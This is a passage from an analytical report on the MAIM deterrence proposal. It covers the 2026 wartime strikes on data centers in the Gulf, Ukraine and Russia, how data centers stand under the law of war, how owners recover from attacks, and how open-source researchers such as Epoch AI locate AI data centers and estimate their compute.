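The mutual vulnerability that MAIM calls for would expose unequal powers to very different losses. Suppose the leading power has 40 equally large data centers and the trailing power has four. The trailing power would have to destroy 36 sites to reduce the leader to its own level, while the leader could end the trailing power's program by destroying four. If each attack independently has a 95% chance of destroying its target, the leader has an 81% chance of destroying all four sites, and the trailing power has a 16% chance of destroying all 36. If each side destroys four sites, the leader keeps 90% of its compute and the trailing power has none left.

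The trailing power does not need to destroy 36 sites if it knows which ones house a dangerous project, which might occupy only three of the leader's 40 data centers. Knowing what each site was doing would then be more useful to it than a list of addresses. But the leader could make that knowledge outdated by moving the project to some of the other 37 data centers, while the trailing power would have no other sites to move its own project to.

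Arnold thinks China can spy on American AI companies more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, because American companies have poor security and work in an open society. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which reveals a good deal about their progress, but he expects foreign agents to have more trouble entering their laboratories. The United States would therefore learn more than China from equal inspection rights, as it would have learned more than the Soviet Union from Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal. Inspections would still give China a reliable way to tell ordinary American data centers from threatening ones, which spying might not provide.

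The United States has better military options than China. It has bases, submarines and bombers within reach of China, while China has no comparable bases near the American mainland. Delaney notes that China's DF-41 and DF-5B missiles could reach American data centers, but American officials would seemingly have no way to know that the warheads were not nuclear. China might therefore have to choose between sabotage by hackers and agents, which might accomplish too little, and a missile attack that the United States could mistake for the start of a nuclear war.

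The trailing power, however, has the stronger motive, because it fears the leader's progress. The leader has little reason to attack a project that is far behind unless it expects that project to catch up or escape control. The leader also has more to lose in an exchange of attacks, because more of its economy depends on AI. A trailing power that expects to stay close behind has less reason to sabotage the leader. China could stay close by copying American models or following their methods, although Delaney doubts that equal models would make China competitive if it had much less compute to run them.

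Russia is a harder case for the scheme. It cannot compete in AI on its own, which Delaney suggests may give it more reason than China to sabotage a leading project. Russia also has few large AI projects to attack, so the victim would have to retaliate against something else or not at all. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a state like Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. They think MAIM lowers this danger by keeping sabotage possible. That requires the United States to leave its projects open to Russian interference as well as Chinese.

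A state that discloses information to a rival also cannot limit how the rival uses it. If China disclosed four data centers to show that it was not attempting a recursion, the United States could use the same addresses in a war over Taiwan. The graduated steps would offer little protection by then. Delaney notes that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. Putting the data centers far from cities would also remove a reason to spare them, which is the risk to civilians.

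## Attacks on data centers in 2026

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine bombed data centers in wars that had started for other reasons. MAIM's supporters had thought that states would probably never need to do this, because milder sabotage would be enough. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by the British research group CEOBS, cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by October 17 and notes that more followed. Microsoft had reported in 2022 that Ukrainian government data centers were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles.

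### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon Web Services rents computing power and storage to other companies. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Banks and payment platforms lost service, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets, including Google, Microsoft and Meta.

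Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. In their Modern War Institute article, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write that the strikes also helped Iran by punishing important American companies and the Gulf businesses that relied on them, and by making the threat of further attacks believable.

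Amazon was still repairing the damage six months later. In September it announced that it could not recover some customers' data. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the loss as data held only at two of the damaged facilities. *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, from the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, reports a larger loss, covering one "availability zone" in the UAE and every zone in Bahrain. Amazon had not finished recovering data in the other two UAE zones.

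An availability zone is one or more data centers with their own power supply and network connections. Cloud companies put the zones in a region some distance apart, so that a fire or power failure affects only one of them. Keeping copies in two zones protects a customer well if the zones fail independently, but a government with enough drones can attack several on the same day. Against this kind of attack, a copy in another country was much safer than a second copy in the same country. Amazon said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

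### Russian strikes on Kyiv

In mid-September Russian forces stepped up their attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications sites. One of the first targets was the De Novo data center in Kyiv. A military expert told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the attack would disrupt the processing of intelligence data (*Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine*, 2026).

On September 25 Russian forces hit an office building in Kyiv that housed a data center belonging to the telecommunications company Datagroup. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that that day's attack on the Solomianskyi district killed people and injured seven others. The next day Russian forces hit a data center belonging to Cosmonova in another office building.

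According to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026), Datagroup said it had kept all its services running from backup sites, while Cosmonova had to shut its data center down, which interrupted broadcasts by several television channels. The attacks also cut off internet access for about 100,000 households, and Ukrainian companies began moving data abroad, as Morales (2026) reported in *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*.

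On September 27 Russia's defense ministry confirmed strikes on data centers belonging to Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, calling them a compulsory "digital detox". The ministry said the two companies provided internet and mobile service to the Ukrainian army, according to InternetUA's *Цифровий детокс* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, suspected that Russia was doing badly on the battlefield and looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine, such as weakening its economy, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Both explanations could be true, because soldiers and civilians use the same mobile networks.

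### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine, along with taxi, delivery and payment services and a large cloud business. Ukrainian drones struck its data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on October 8, its Kaluga site on October 9 and one near Vladimir on October 11. Yandex said the Sasovo and Vladimir sites had stopped working completely and that part of the Kaluga site was out of action, as Benson (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*. Many of the millions of Russians who use these services daily could not call a taxi, pay for things or check their email. Banks, shops and news sites that stored data with Yandex also had outages.

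Meduza, citing BBC News Russian, reports that Yandex regularly practiced shutting down one of its six main data centers and moving the work to the others. This was not enough preparation for the strikes. For example, if six equally large data centers each run at 80% of capacity, five can handle all the work by running at 96%, but four would have to run at 120%, so some services would have to stop. After the third strike, Yandex's cloud business went into emergency mode and advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors. The company also changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for drone attacks.

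Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that Yandex had not restored normal service by October 12. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* says repairs would reportedly take months.

On October 14, Ukrainian drones hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building at Balakovo on the Volga. Photographs suggested damage to the building, and the wider attack on the city killed one person, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). NV's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* (2026) reports that satellites detected fires at the site.

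Sberbank said that all its services were working normally, but the Balakovo data center was still under construction, so an attack on it was unlikely to interrupt any. Some Russian commentators still took Sberbank's statement as proof that it protected its data centers better than Yandex did, which was unfair to Yandex. Such judgments had practical importance because a decree that President Putin issued in August allows the state to take over the administration of poorly protected facilities.

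Four days later, someone tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, and some claimed that Russia had ordered the attack. CEOBS thinks the arsonists were more likely targeting equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service.

### Why the attackers chose these sites

President Zelensky said Ukraine was responding in kind to Russian attacks, including those on data centers, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report published by KSL, suggests that Ukraine also wanted to hinder Russia's AI development. The three Yandex sites contained all of the company's operating supercomputers, which it used to train AI models. Russian state media reported in 2024 that Balakovo would house the country's largest supercomputer, which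 Sberbank planned to start using in 2027.

The Yandex strikes fit either motive, because an attack on the company's main data centers would disrupt both AI research and daily life. The Balakovo attack is better evidence that Ukraine was interested in AI, since the site probably wasn't running any services yet. But Ukraine was also attacking refineries, ports and online retailers, and the Balakovo site, a large new building owned by Russia's biggest bank, would have been an attractive economic target even without a supercomputer.

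Even if Ukraine wanted to hold back Russian AI, it was not stopping a bid for dominance, because Russian models trail the best American and Chinese ones. Sberbank estimates the gap at up to nine months. A Kremlin-aligned university has put it at three to five years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The attacks are therefore weak evidence for MAIM's forecast that states would attack a rival to keep it from building superintelligence.

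The attacks are also weak evidence about the danger of escalation. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine bombed data centers in Russia, but the two countries had been at war for more than four years, and Ukraine had already struck many other valuable targets there. China or the United States might react very differently to a first attack in peacetime.

None of the data centers attacked was secret. Amazon had announced its cloud regions in Bahrain and the UAE years earlier, although it does not usually publish street addresses. Yandex described its supercomputers on its website. The Ukrainian companies sold internet and hosting services to the public, some from office buildings in the capital. Most of the struck sites served ordinary businesses, which want to know roughly where their data is because distance affects speed and location determines which laws apply. A government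 that trained AI only for its own use would have no customers to inform, so these attacks cannot show how long a secret data center would survive.

### Data centers under the law of war

Iran and Russia both justified some of their attacks by saying that the data centers served enemy forces. The main treaty on which targets are lawful is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It binds Russia and Ukraine, and many of its rules are also customary law, which binds states such as Iran that have not ratified the treaty. Under the treaty, a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

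A data center that processes an army's intelligence could meet this test even if most of its customers were shops and hospitals. The attacker would still have to take precautions to spare civilians, and could not lawfully attack if the expected civilian harm were excessive compared with the military advantage. Deaths and damaged buildings clearly count as harm, but lawyers disagree about how much weight an attacker must give to lost medical records or a week without electronic payments.

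Economic importance alone generally does not make a building a lawful target. The United States takes a broader view of lawful targets, which includes industries that sustain an enemy's war effort. The treaty also forbids reprisals against civilian property. Ukraine therefore could not justify the Yandex strikes by pointing to what Russia had done in Kyiv, and would need to show that each site contributed to Russian military action.

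The Balakovo data center raises a further problem because it is close to the nuclear power plant that supplies its electricity. The treaty restricts attacks on military targets near nuclear plants if the attacks could cause a dangerous release of radiation. Neither the plant nor a nearby hydroelectric station reported damage.

### What an owner can copy and what it has to replace

Software, data and trained models can survive the destruction of a data center if the owner has copied them elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can send it to another country in less than half an hour. Training data may take much longer, since a thousand terabytes would need more than nine days on the same connection. An owner who waits for the first air-raid warning to start copying will probably lose some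 of it.

Developers also save copies of a model at intervals during training. If they send each copy to another site, an attack on the training site destroys only the progress made since the last copy. But every extra copy gives spies another place to steal the model from. A leading power has more reason to worry about theft than a trailing one, whose rivals may already have better models.

Damaged chips, transformers, cooling equipment and buildings have to be repaired or replaced. An attack that destroys power and cooling equipment may stop the chips for months, even if it leaves them intact. By mid-October neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether its supercomputers were damaged, so nobody outside the companies could tell how much computing power Russia had permanently lost.

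Amazon's customers recovered more easily because they could move to data centers that Amazon already ran in dozens of other places, without replacing anything themselves. Amazon has to replace the damaged equipment, but it can buy the chips it needs from American suppliers.

Western sanctions will make even Yandex's older chips hard to replace. Its supercomputers used Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020 and has roughly a third of the speed of an H100 in typical AI training. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet expert, told Reuters that importers have to use expensive, indirect routes and find sellers who are not afraid of sanctions. Two weeks before the Balakovo strike, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said the difficulty of buying modern chips was the main reason Russia was behind in AI.

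Sberbank was negotiating to buy Chinese chips, but its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, had described dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, as an even greater obstacle. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, and much of this work has to be adapted before it will run on another company's chips. After an attack, Russian engineers may therefore still have all their software but be unable to run it on the only replacement chips they can buy until they adapt it.

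Recovery takes much longer when the supply of chips is restricted. Suppose two countries each lose half their compute. The first had been doubling its compute every year and can still buy chips at the planned rate, so it regains its old level in about seven months. The second can obtain only enough chips each year to replace a fifth of its original compute, so it needs two and a half years. By then, a rival that was not attacked and doubled its compute every year would have almost six times as much as it had at the time of the attack.

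A trailing power with few data centers also loses a larger share of its compute when one is destroyed. It can keep copies of its models abroad, but it needs chips to run them, and renting a foreign data center exposes its models to another government. A country that can make its own AI chips is better placed than Russia, as long as its factories survive and produce enough. For a country that can't, protecting its existing chips may matter more than keeping another copy of the model.

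### The UAE's plan for a dispersed campus

The UAE had much larger data centers to protect than the two Amazon sites that Iran hit. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, it announced a 10-square-mile (26-square-kilometer) campus for AI data centers in Abu Dhabi that would use 5 gigawatts of power, enough for several million H100 chips. That is about 80 times the capacity of Yandex's Kaluga site, which Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* gives as 63 megawatts.

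Stargate UAE is a $30 billion group of data centers with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners. Construction of the first phase began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026.

In April 2026 Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The exact location was not public at the time, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the map was correct. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also attacked. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

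Reuters spoke about changes to the project with six people who declined to be named, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

| Reported change | How firm it was | Who told Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| A network of data centers across the country instead of one campus | Likely | Four sources |
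| Air defenses, including interceptors and electronic jamming | Already part of the redesign | Three sources |
| The first phase stays where it is, with added protection | Expected | Two sources |
| Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains | Under consideration | Two sources |
| Blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling | Likely | One source |

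The sources also said officials were considering building some of the other data centers underground. G42 did not confirm any of these changes. It told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that the project's details were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. OpenAI, another partner, said only that it was making good progress. Citing people familiar with the matter, MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the campus.

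Reuters could not determine how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and construction time. If the UAE divided the 5 gigawatts among 25 sites of 200 megawatts each, an attack that destroyed one site would destroy 4% of the capacity. The main expenses would include a separate power connection, cooling system, guards and backup equipment for each site. Air defenses that could have protected one campus would have to cover 25 sites, or leave some of them open to attack.

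Dispersal would also make it harder to train a large model, but it would be less of a problem for running finished models, which is another part of the plan. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first phase alone could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the world's most advanced models.

Air defenses would have to stop nearly every drone. If they have a 90% chance of shooting down each drone and Iran sends 20 at one building, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets through. If they have a 99% chance of shooting down each drone, that falls to 18%. A single drone may not destroy the building, but it can do serious damage if it hits a transformer or a cooling plant. Brookings warns that hardening and air defenses are costly and may still fail against a long campaign of cheap drone attacks, or against attacks on the power supply.

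Burying a data center protects the chips better than the equipment that serves them. A 200-megawatt site in a desert country would need about 7,000 cubic meters of water a day if evaporation carried away all its heat. The pipes, vents and cooling towers that take the heat out of the mountain would also give an attacker targets on the surface. American bombers aimed at ventilation shafts when they attacked the Fordow enrichment plant, and a large data center would need much more cooling than Fordow did. Iran has no comparable bombers or bombs, however, so a mountain could protect the chips from Iranian drones even if the site stopped working for a time.

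The UAE is mostly flat desert, with mountains in the north and northeast. Data centers built inside those mountains could be closer to Iran than the Abu Dhabi campus is, which would leave less time to detect and shoot down incoming drones. They would also need new power lines and long tunnels, and the digging would be hard to hide from satellites.

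## How well AI data centers can be found

Digging into a mountain can reveal a data center, but so can other preparations. Before any chips run, the owner has to clear land, connect a power supply, install cooling equipment and buy thousands of chips from one of a few companies. Outsiders can follow much of this in satellite images, public records and company accounts. The more they learn this way, the less a later declaration would add.

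### The signs of a large data center

Construction is usually the first sign. Large AI data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the AI industry. During that time, satellites can photograph the cleared ground, walls and roofs. Even free, low-resolution images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show land clearing and new buildings.

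A finished AI data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish it. Cooling units with fans stand on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row beside the building. A substation connects the site to the electrical grid, and even a site that starts with its own power plant almost always gets a substation eventually.

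These features also create paperwork. Developers apply to utilities for a grid connection, and according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, Epoch's researchers search the queues of these applications, among other sources, for new sites. In the United States, diesel generators normally require an air quality permit. The permit application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often the address, owner and blueprints. Other countries publish less information.

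A large site also needs builders, technicians and guards. Their cars fill the parking lots, and some of them may talk to journalists or foreign agents.

Chip sales show who has compute, but not where it is. Epoch AI estimates global sales from companies' financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By Epoch's calculation, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A researcher who knows how many chips a company has bought can compare that total with the capacity of its known buildings to see roughly how much of its compute is unaccounted for.

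### Epoch AI's census

Epoch's researchers learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases, then look for their exact locations. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. American analysts similarly found Soviet missile sites in 1961 by comparing launch pads with those at a known test range. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, Epoch's researchers also happened to find new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

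The next step is to estimate how much power the chips use, called IT power. All of that power becomes heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much there is:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

Epoch estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the same building implied almost exactly the same figure.

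Omaha was a good case. Epoch thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because its researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

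Epoch then converts power into compute. If each chip and its share of the other equipment needs 1.5 kilowatts, for example, a building with 150 megawatts of IT power can run 100,000 chips. Epoch often has to guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months before the building opened.

Epoch AI's census of AI data centers grew quickly. The first version, in late 2025, covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the world total, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By late November 2026, the census covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

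The other half is not necessarily secret. Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and starts with the largest, so it misses many data centers under 100 megawatts that nobody is trying to hide. Its coverage tripled in about a year, which suggests that effort was the main limit. Private companies also track data centers. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An intelligence agency can add intercepted messages, agents and better satellites, so a major power probably knows at least as much as Epoch's census shows.

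Even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it, because AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud providers under contracts that are often secret. Satellite images alone therefore cannot identify the dangerous projects that MAIM is meant to stop.

### What outsiders learned about Horinger

Most sites in the census are American, so China is a better test of what outsiders can learn about a trailing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centers. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, built it at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

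Huawei's campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch, found far fewer cooling towers on the northern zone's buildings and concluded that those buildings probably did not house powerful AI chips. The American plan to hide MX missiles relied on shelters that looked the same whether or not they held a missile. Huawei's similar buildings did not provide the same protection, because their rooftop equipment showed which ones could cool AI chips.

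Four finished buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling equipment, enough for an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power. To find out which were running, the researchers looked for signs of activity. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when the blades are turning because a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log of the construction, also mentions cars parked in front of a building. By August 2026 three of the four were operating. A local government notice indicated that workers had completed the fourth around September 23, and Epoch expected it to open in December.

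Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips filled the racks. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That gave Horinger about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Later that month Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers the figure to about 5.5%.

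| Fact about Horinger | What outsiders could tell | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Exact | Satellite images |
| IT power in use | About 170 megawatts | Cooling equipment and a reported occupancy rate |
| Compute | 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval) | Power and Huawei's chip sales |
| Activity | Which buildings were running | Moving fans, vapor and parked cars |
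| Growth | About 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028 | A building under construction and reported plans |
| Users and their projects | Very little | Huawei's general descriptions |

A declaration would add much more to some facts in the table than to others. A rival that can buy satellite images would learn nothing new from the address, which is the fact an attacker needs most. The exact number of chips would remove a fourfold uncertainty, and an account of what the chips were doing would be almost entirely new.

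Horinger is weaker evidence about what China could keep secret, because nobody was hiding it. Officials held a ceremony before the land clearing began, and Epoch's power figures depend partly on a published rate for how full the area's racks are, about 76%. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that a Chinese conference in 2025 also released a national total of 788 exaflops (788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), about as much as 800,000 H100s can perform. Global Times' *China's AI computing power breaks new ground at WAIC* (2026) reports that the company Sugon exhibited a system designed for 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. If Beijing wanted to conceal a new site, it could stop such announcements, and researchers would have to rely on images without knowing where to look.

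Outsiders also know much less about China's other sites. Cottier and Bye found two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. But they estimated that Horinger had used only about 11% of the 910C chips available by August, and sales figures do not show where the rest went.

### The smallest site that outsiders can find

Smaller sites leave fainter signs. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, tried to identify the size below which detection stops working. They wanted to know whether an international agreement could control all the compute that could be used to break its rules.

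| Site, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Usual cooling equipment | How it looks from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Like countless other buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, so its row of large cooling towers stands out beside such a small building. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The cooling equipment for a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents does not look out of place.

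Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centers. A data center uses a lot of power around the clock, while most offices and shops use much less at night. Researchers estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check. They estimated 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary commercial customers use about that much power. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power, so even a large load needs further checking. An outsider would also need the utility's cooperation to see the records.

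Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that researchers using open sources can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that. Their evidence on satellite images comes from one analysis, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognizes data centers. The program identified every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. A program that could recognize half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The test is better evidence that small sites are harder to recognize than that the limit is exactly 10 megawatts.

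The limit is also less reliable if the owner is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes Horinger (81,000), although they thought a site at the upper end would be hard to hide. They also acknowledged that intelligence agencies may find smaller sites than open researchers can. Microsoft and several Chinese companies have put data centers underwater, where satellites cannot see the computers, but the known ones are small and still depend on power cables from the shore.

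A trailing country's data centers may be easier to find than a leading country's with the same amount of compute. Epoch's figures imply that Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power for each H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 in the United States needs about 0.85. At those rates, a site with 10 megawatts of IT power would hold almost 12,000 H100-equivalents with Colossus 2's mix of chips and fewer than 5,000 with Huawei's. Export controls that keep a country from buying efficient chips therefore make its data centers larger and hotter for the same compute. The searcher's advantage will shrink if Chinese chips become more efficient.

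How large a hidden site must be to matter depends on what an agreement prohibits. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban any training run above a fixed number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. At 40% of peak speed, about 320 H100s could reach the lowest limit in 90 days. They would draw about a third of a megawatt, far too little to attract attention. Reaching the highest limit in the same time would take about 320,000 H100s, which outsiders would probably notice. But a hidden site with 80,000 could reach that limit in about a year.

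### Compute that nobody has located

A count of the world's AI chips sets an upper limit on how much compute could be hidden, even if nobody knows where the chips are. Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The researchers had placed only about 15% at identified sites, a figure from before Epoch expanded its census. Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to owners, they attributed 1.12 million to China in general and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

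Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this number as an upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound is generous because the missing chips probably belong to many owners in many countries, most of whom have simply never said what they bought.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, proposed slowing AI research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow development together. The group estimated that a competent Chinese effort to hide compute, begun a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States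 unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the US government carries out the plan's policies competently.

These small percentages amount to many chips because the total is growing fast. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median estimate was reportedly about 1.5 million, or 0.75% of the total, before allowing for the chance that the United States would discover the project later. That is slightly more than Colossus 2 has today and 18 times as many as Horinger. 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁷ operations in less than three weeks.

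The danger of such a stock depends on both how it compares with competitors' compute and whether it is enough to build a dangerous model. The scenario assumes that about half the world's compute, or 100 million H100-equivalents, goes to AI research. One branch includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, 0.5% of that amount, and the group expects it to progress slowly. But if better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, even a small project may eventually have enough.

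The estimate is more speculative than Epoch's census. It concerns a future agreement, and its authors disagreed about the covert-project analysis. It is also a smaller share of the total than the 5% that a million missing chips would be today. Much of the difference comes from the plan's assumption that governments with intelligence agencies would be looking, rather than a few researchers with public data.

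Proving that a state has secret data centers requires finding far fewer of them than destroying its hidden compute would. Suppose a state divides 1.5 million H100-equivalents among 150 secret sites of 10,000 each, and each site has a 2% chance of discovery in a given year. A rival would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one site that year, which is enough to prove that the state has broken an agreement. But an attacker who wants to destroy the hidden compute has to find nearly all 150 sites, and would find an average of three a year. Hiding compute can therefore be a poor way to cheat but still a good way to protect it from attack, unless the first discovery reveals a pattern that exposes the other sites.

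### Training spread over several sites

Many small sites can train a large model only if they work together. In the usual method, each group of chips processes its own batch of data and calculates small changes to the model. The groups then average their changes before starting the next step, perhaps a few seconds later. For a model with a trillion parameters, each exchange would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If each step took 10 seconds of calculation, the chips would spend more than 99% of their time waiting.

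A faster connection, at 10 terabits per second, cuts the same exchange to less than two seconds. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model in several data centers in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that a dedicated fiber network would link its large AI sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin. In December 2025, China opened a research network that connects 40 cities over 1,243 miles (2,000 kilometers). Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, repeats the claim that the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center, but this claim does not show that anyone has used the network to train a leading model.

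Another approach is to let each site work alone for longer. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method in which sites exchanged data 500 times less often and trained small models about as well. With 10-second steps, a site would calculate for about 83 minutes before each exchange, so even the 27-minute delay would be tolerable. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s across three continents, about a hundredth of the compute at a 10,000-chip site. However, the sites' versions of the model diverge between exchanges, which can waste some of the work.

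Some newer training methods are easier to divide among sites. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing practice answers, and separate sites can do this with little communication.

The leading companies have so far used these techniques to connect very large sites, not to replace them with small ones. Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and notes that larger sites make it easier to train more capable models. The companies want speed and have little reason to hide. A trailing power that feared attack might accept slower training to disperse its data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better methods of distributed training to make compute limits harder to enforce, because the same work could then run at more, smaller sites.

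### Data centers compared with mobile missiles

| | Mobile missile launcher | Large AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A heavy truck with a few service vehicles | One or more large buildings with a substation and cooling equipment |
| Movement | Up to 40 kilometers away after an hour on the road | None |
| Heat | Little while parked with the engine off | Tens or hundreds of megawatts, day and night |
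| Time needed to be useful | Less than an hour to prepare and fire, in some exercises | One to several years of construction, then weeks or months of training |
| Dispersal | Each launcher can fire alone | Sites need good connections to train one model, but not to run finished ones |

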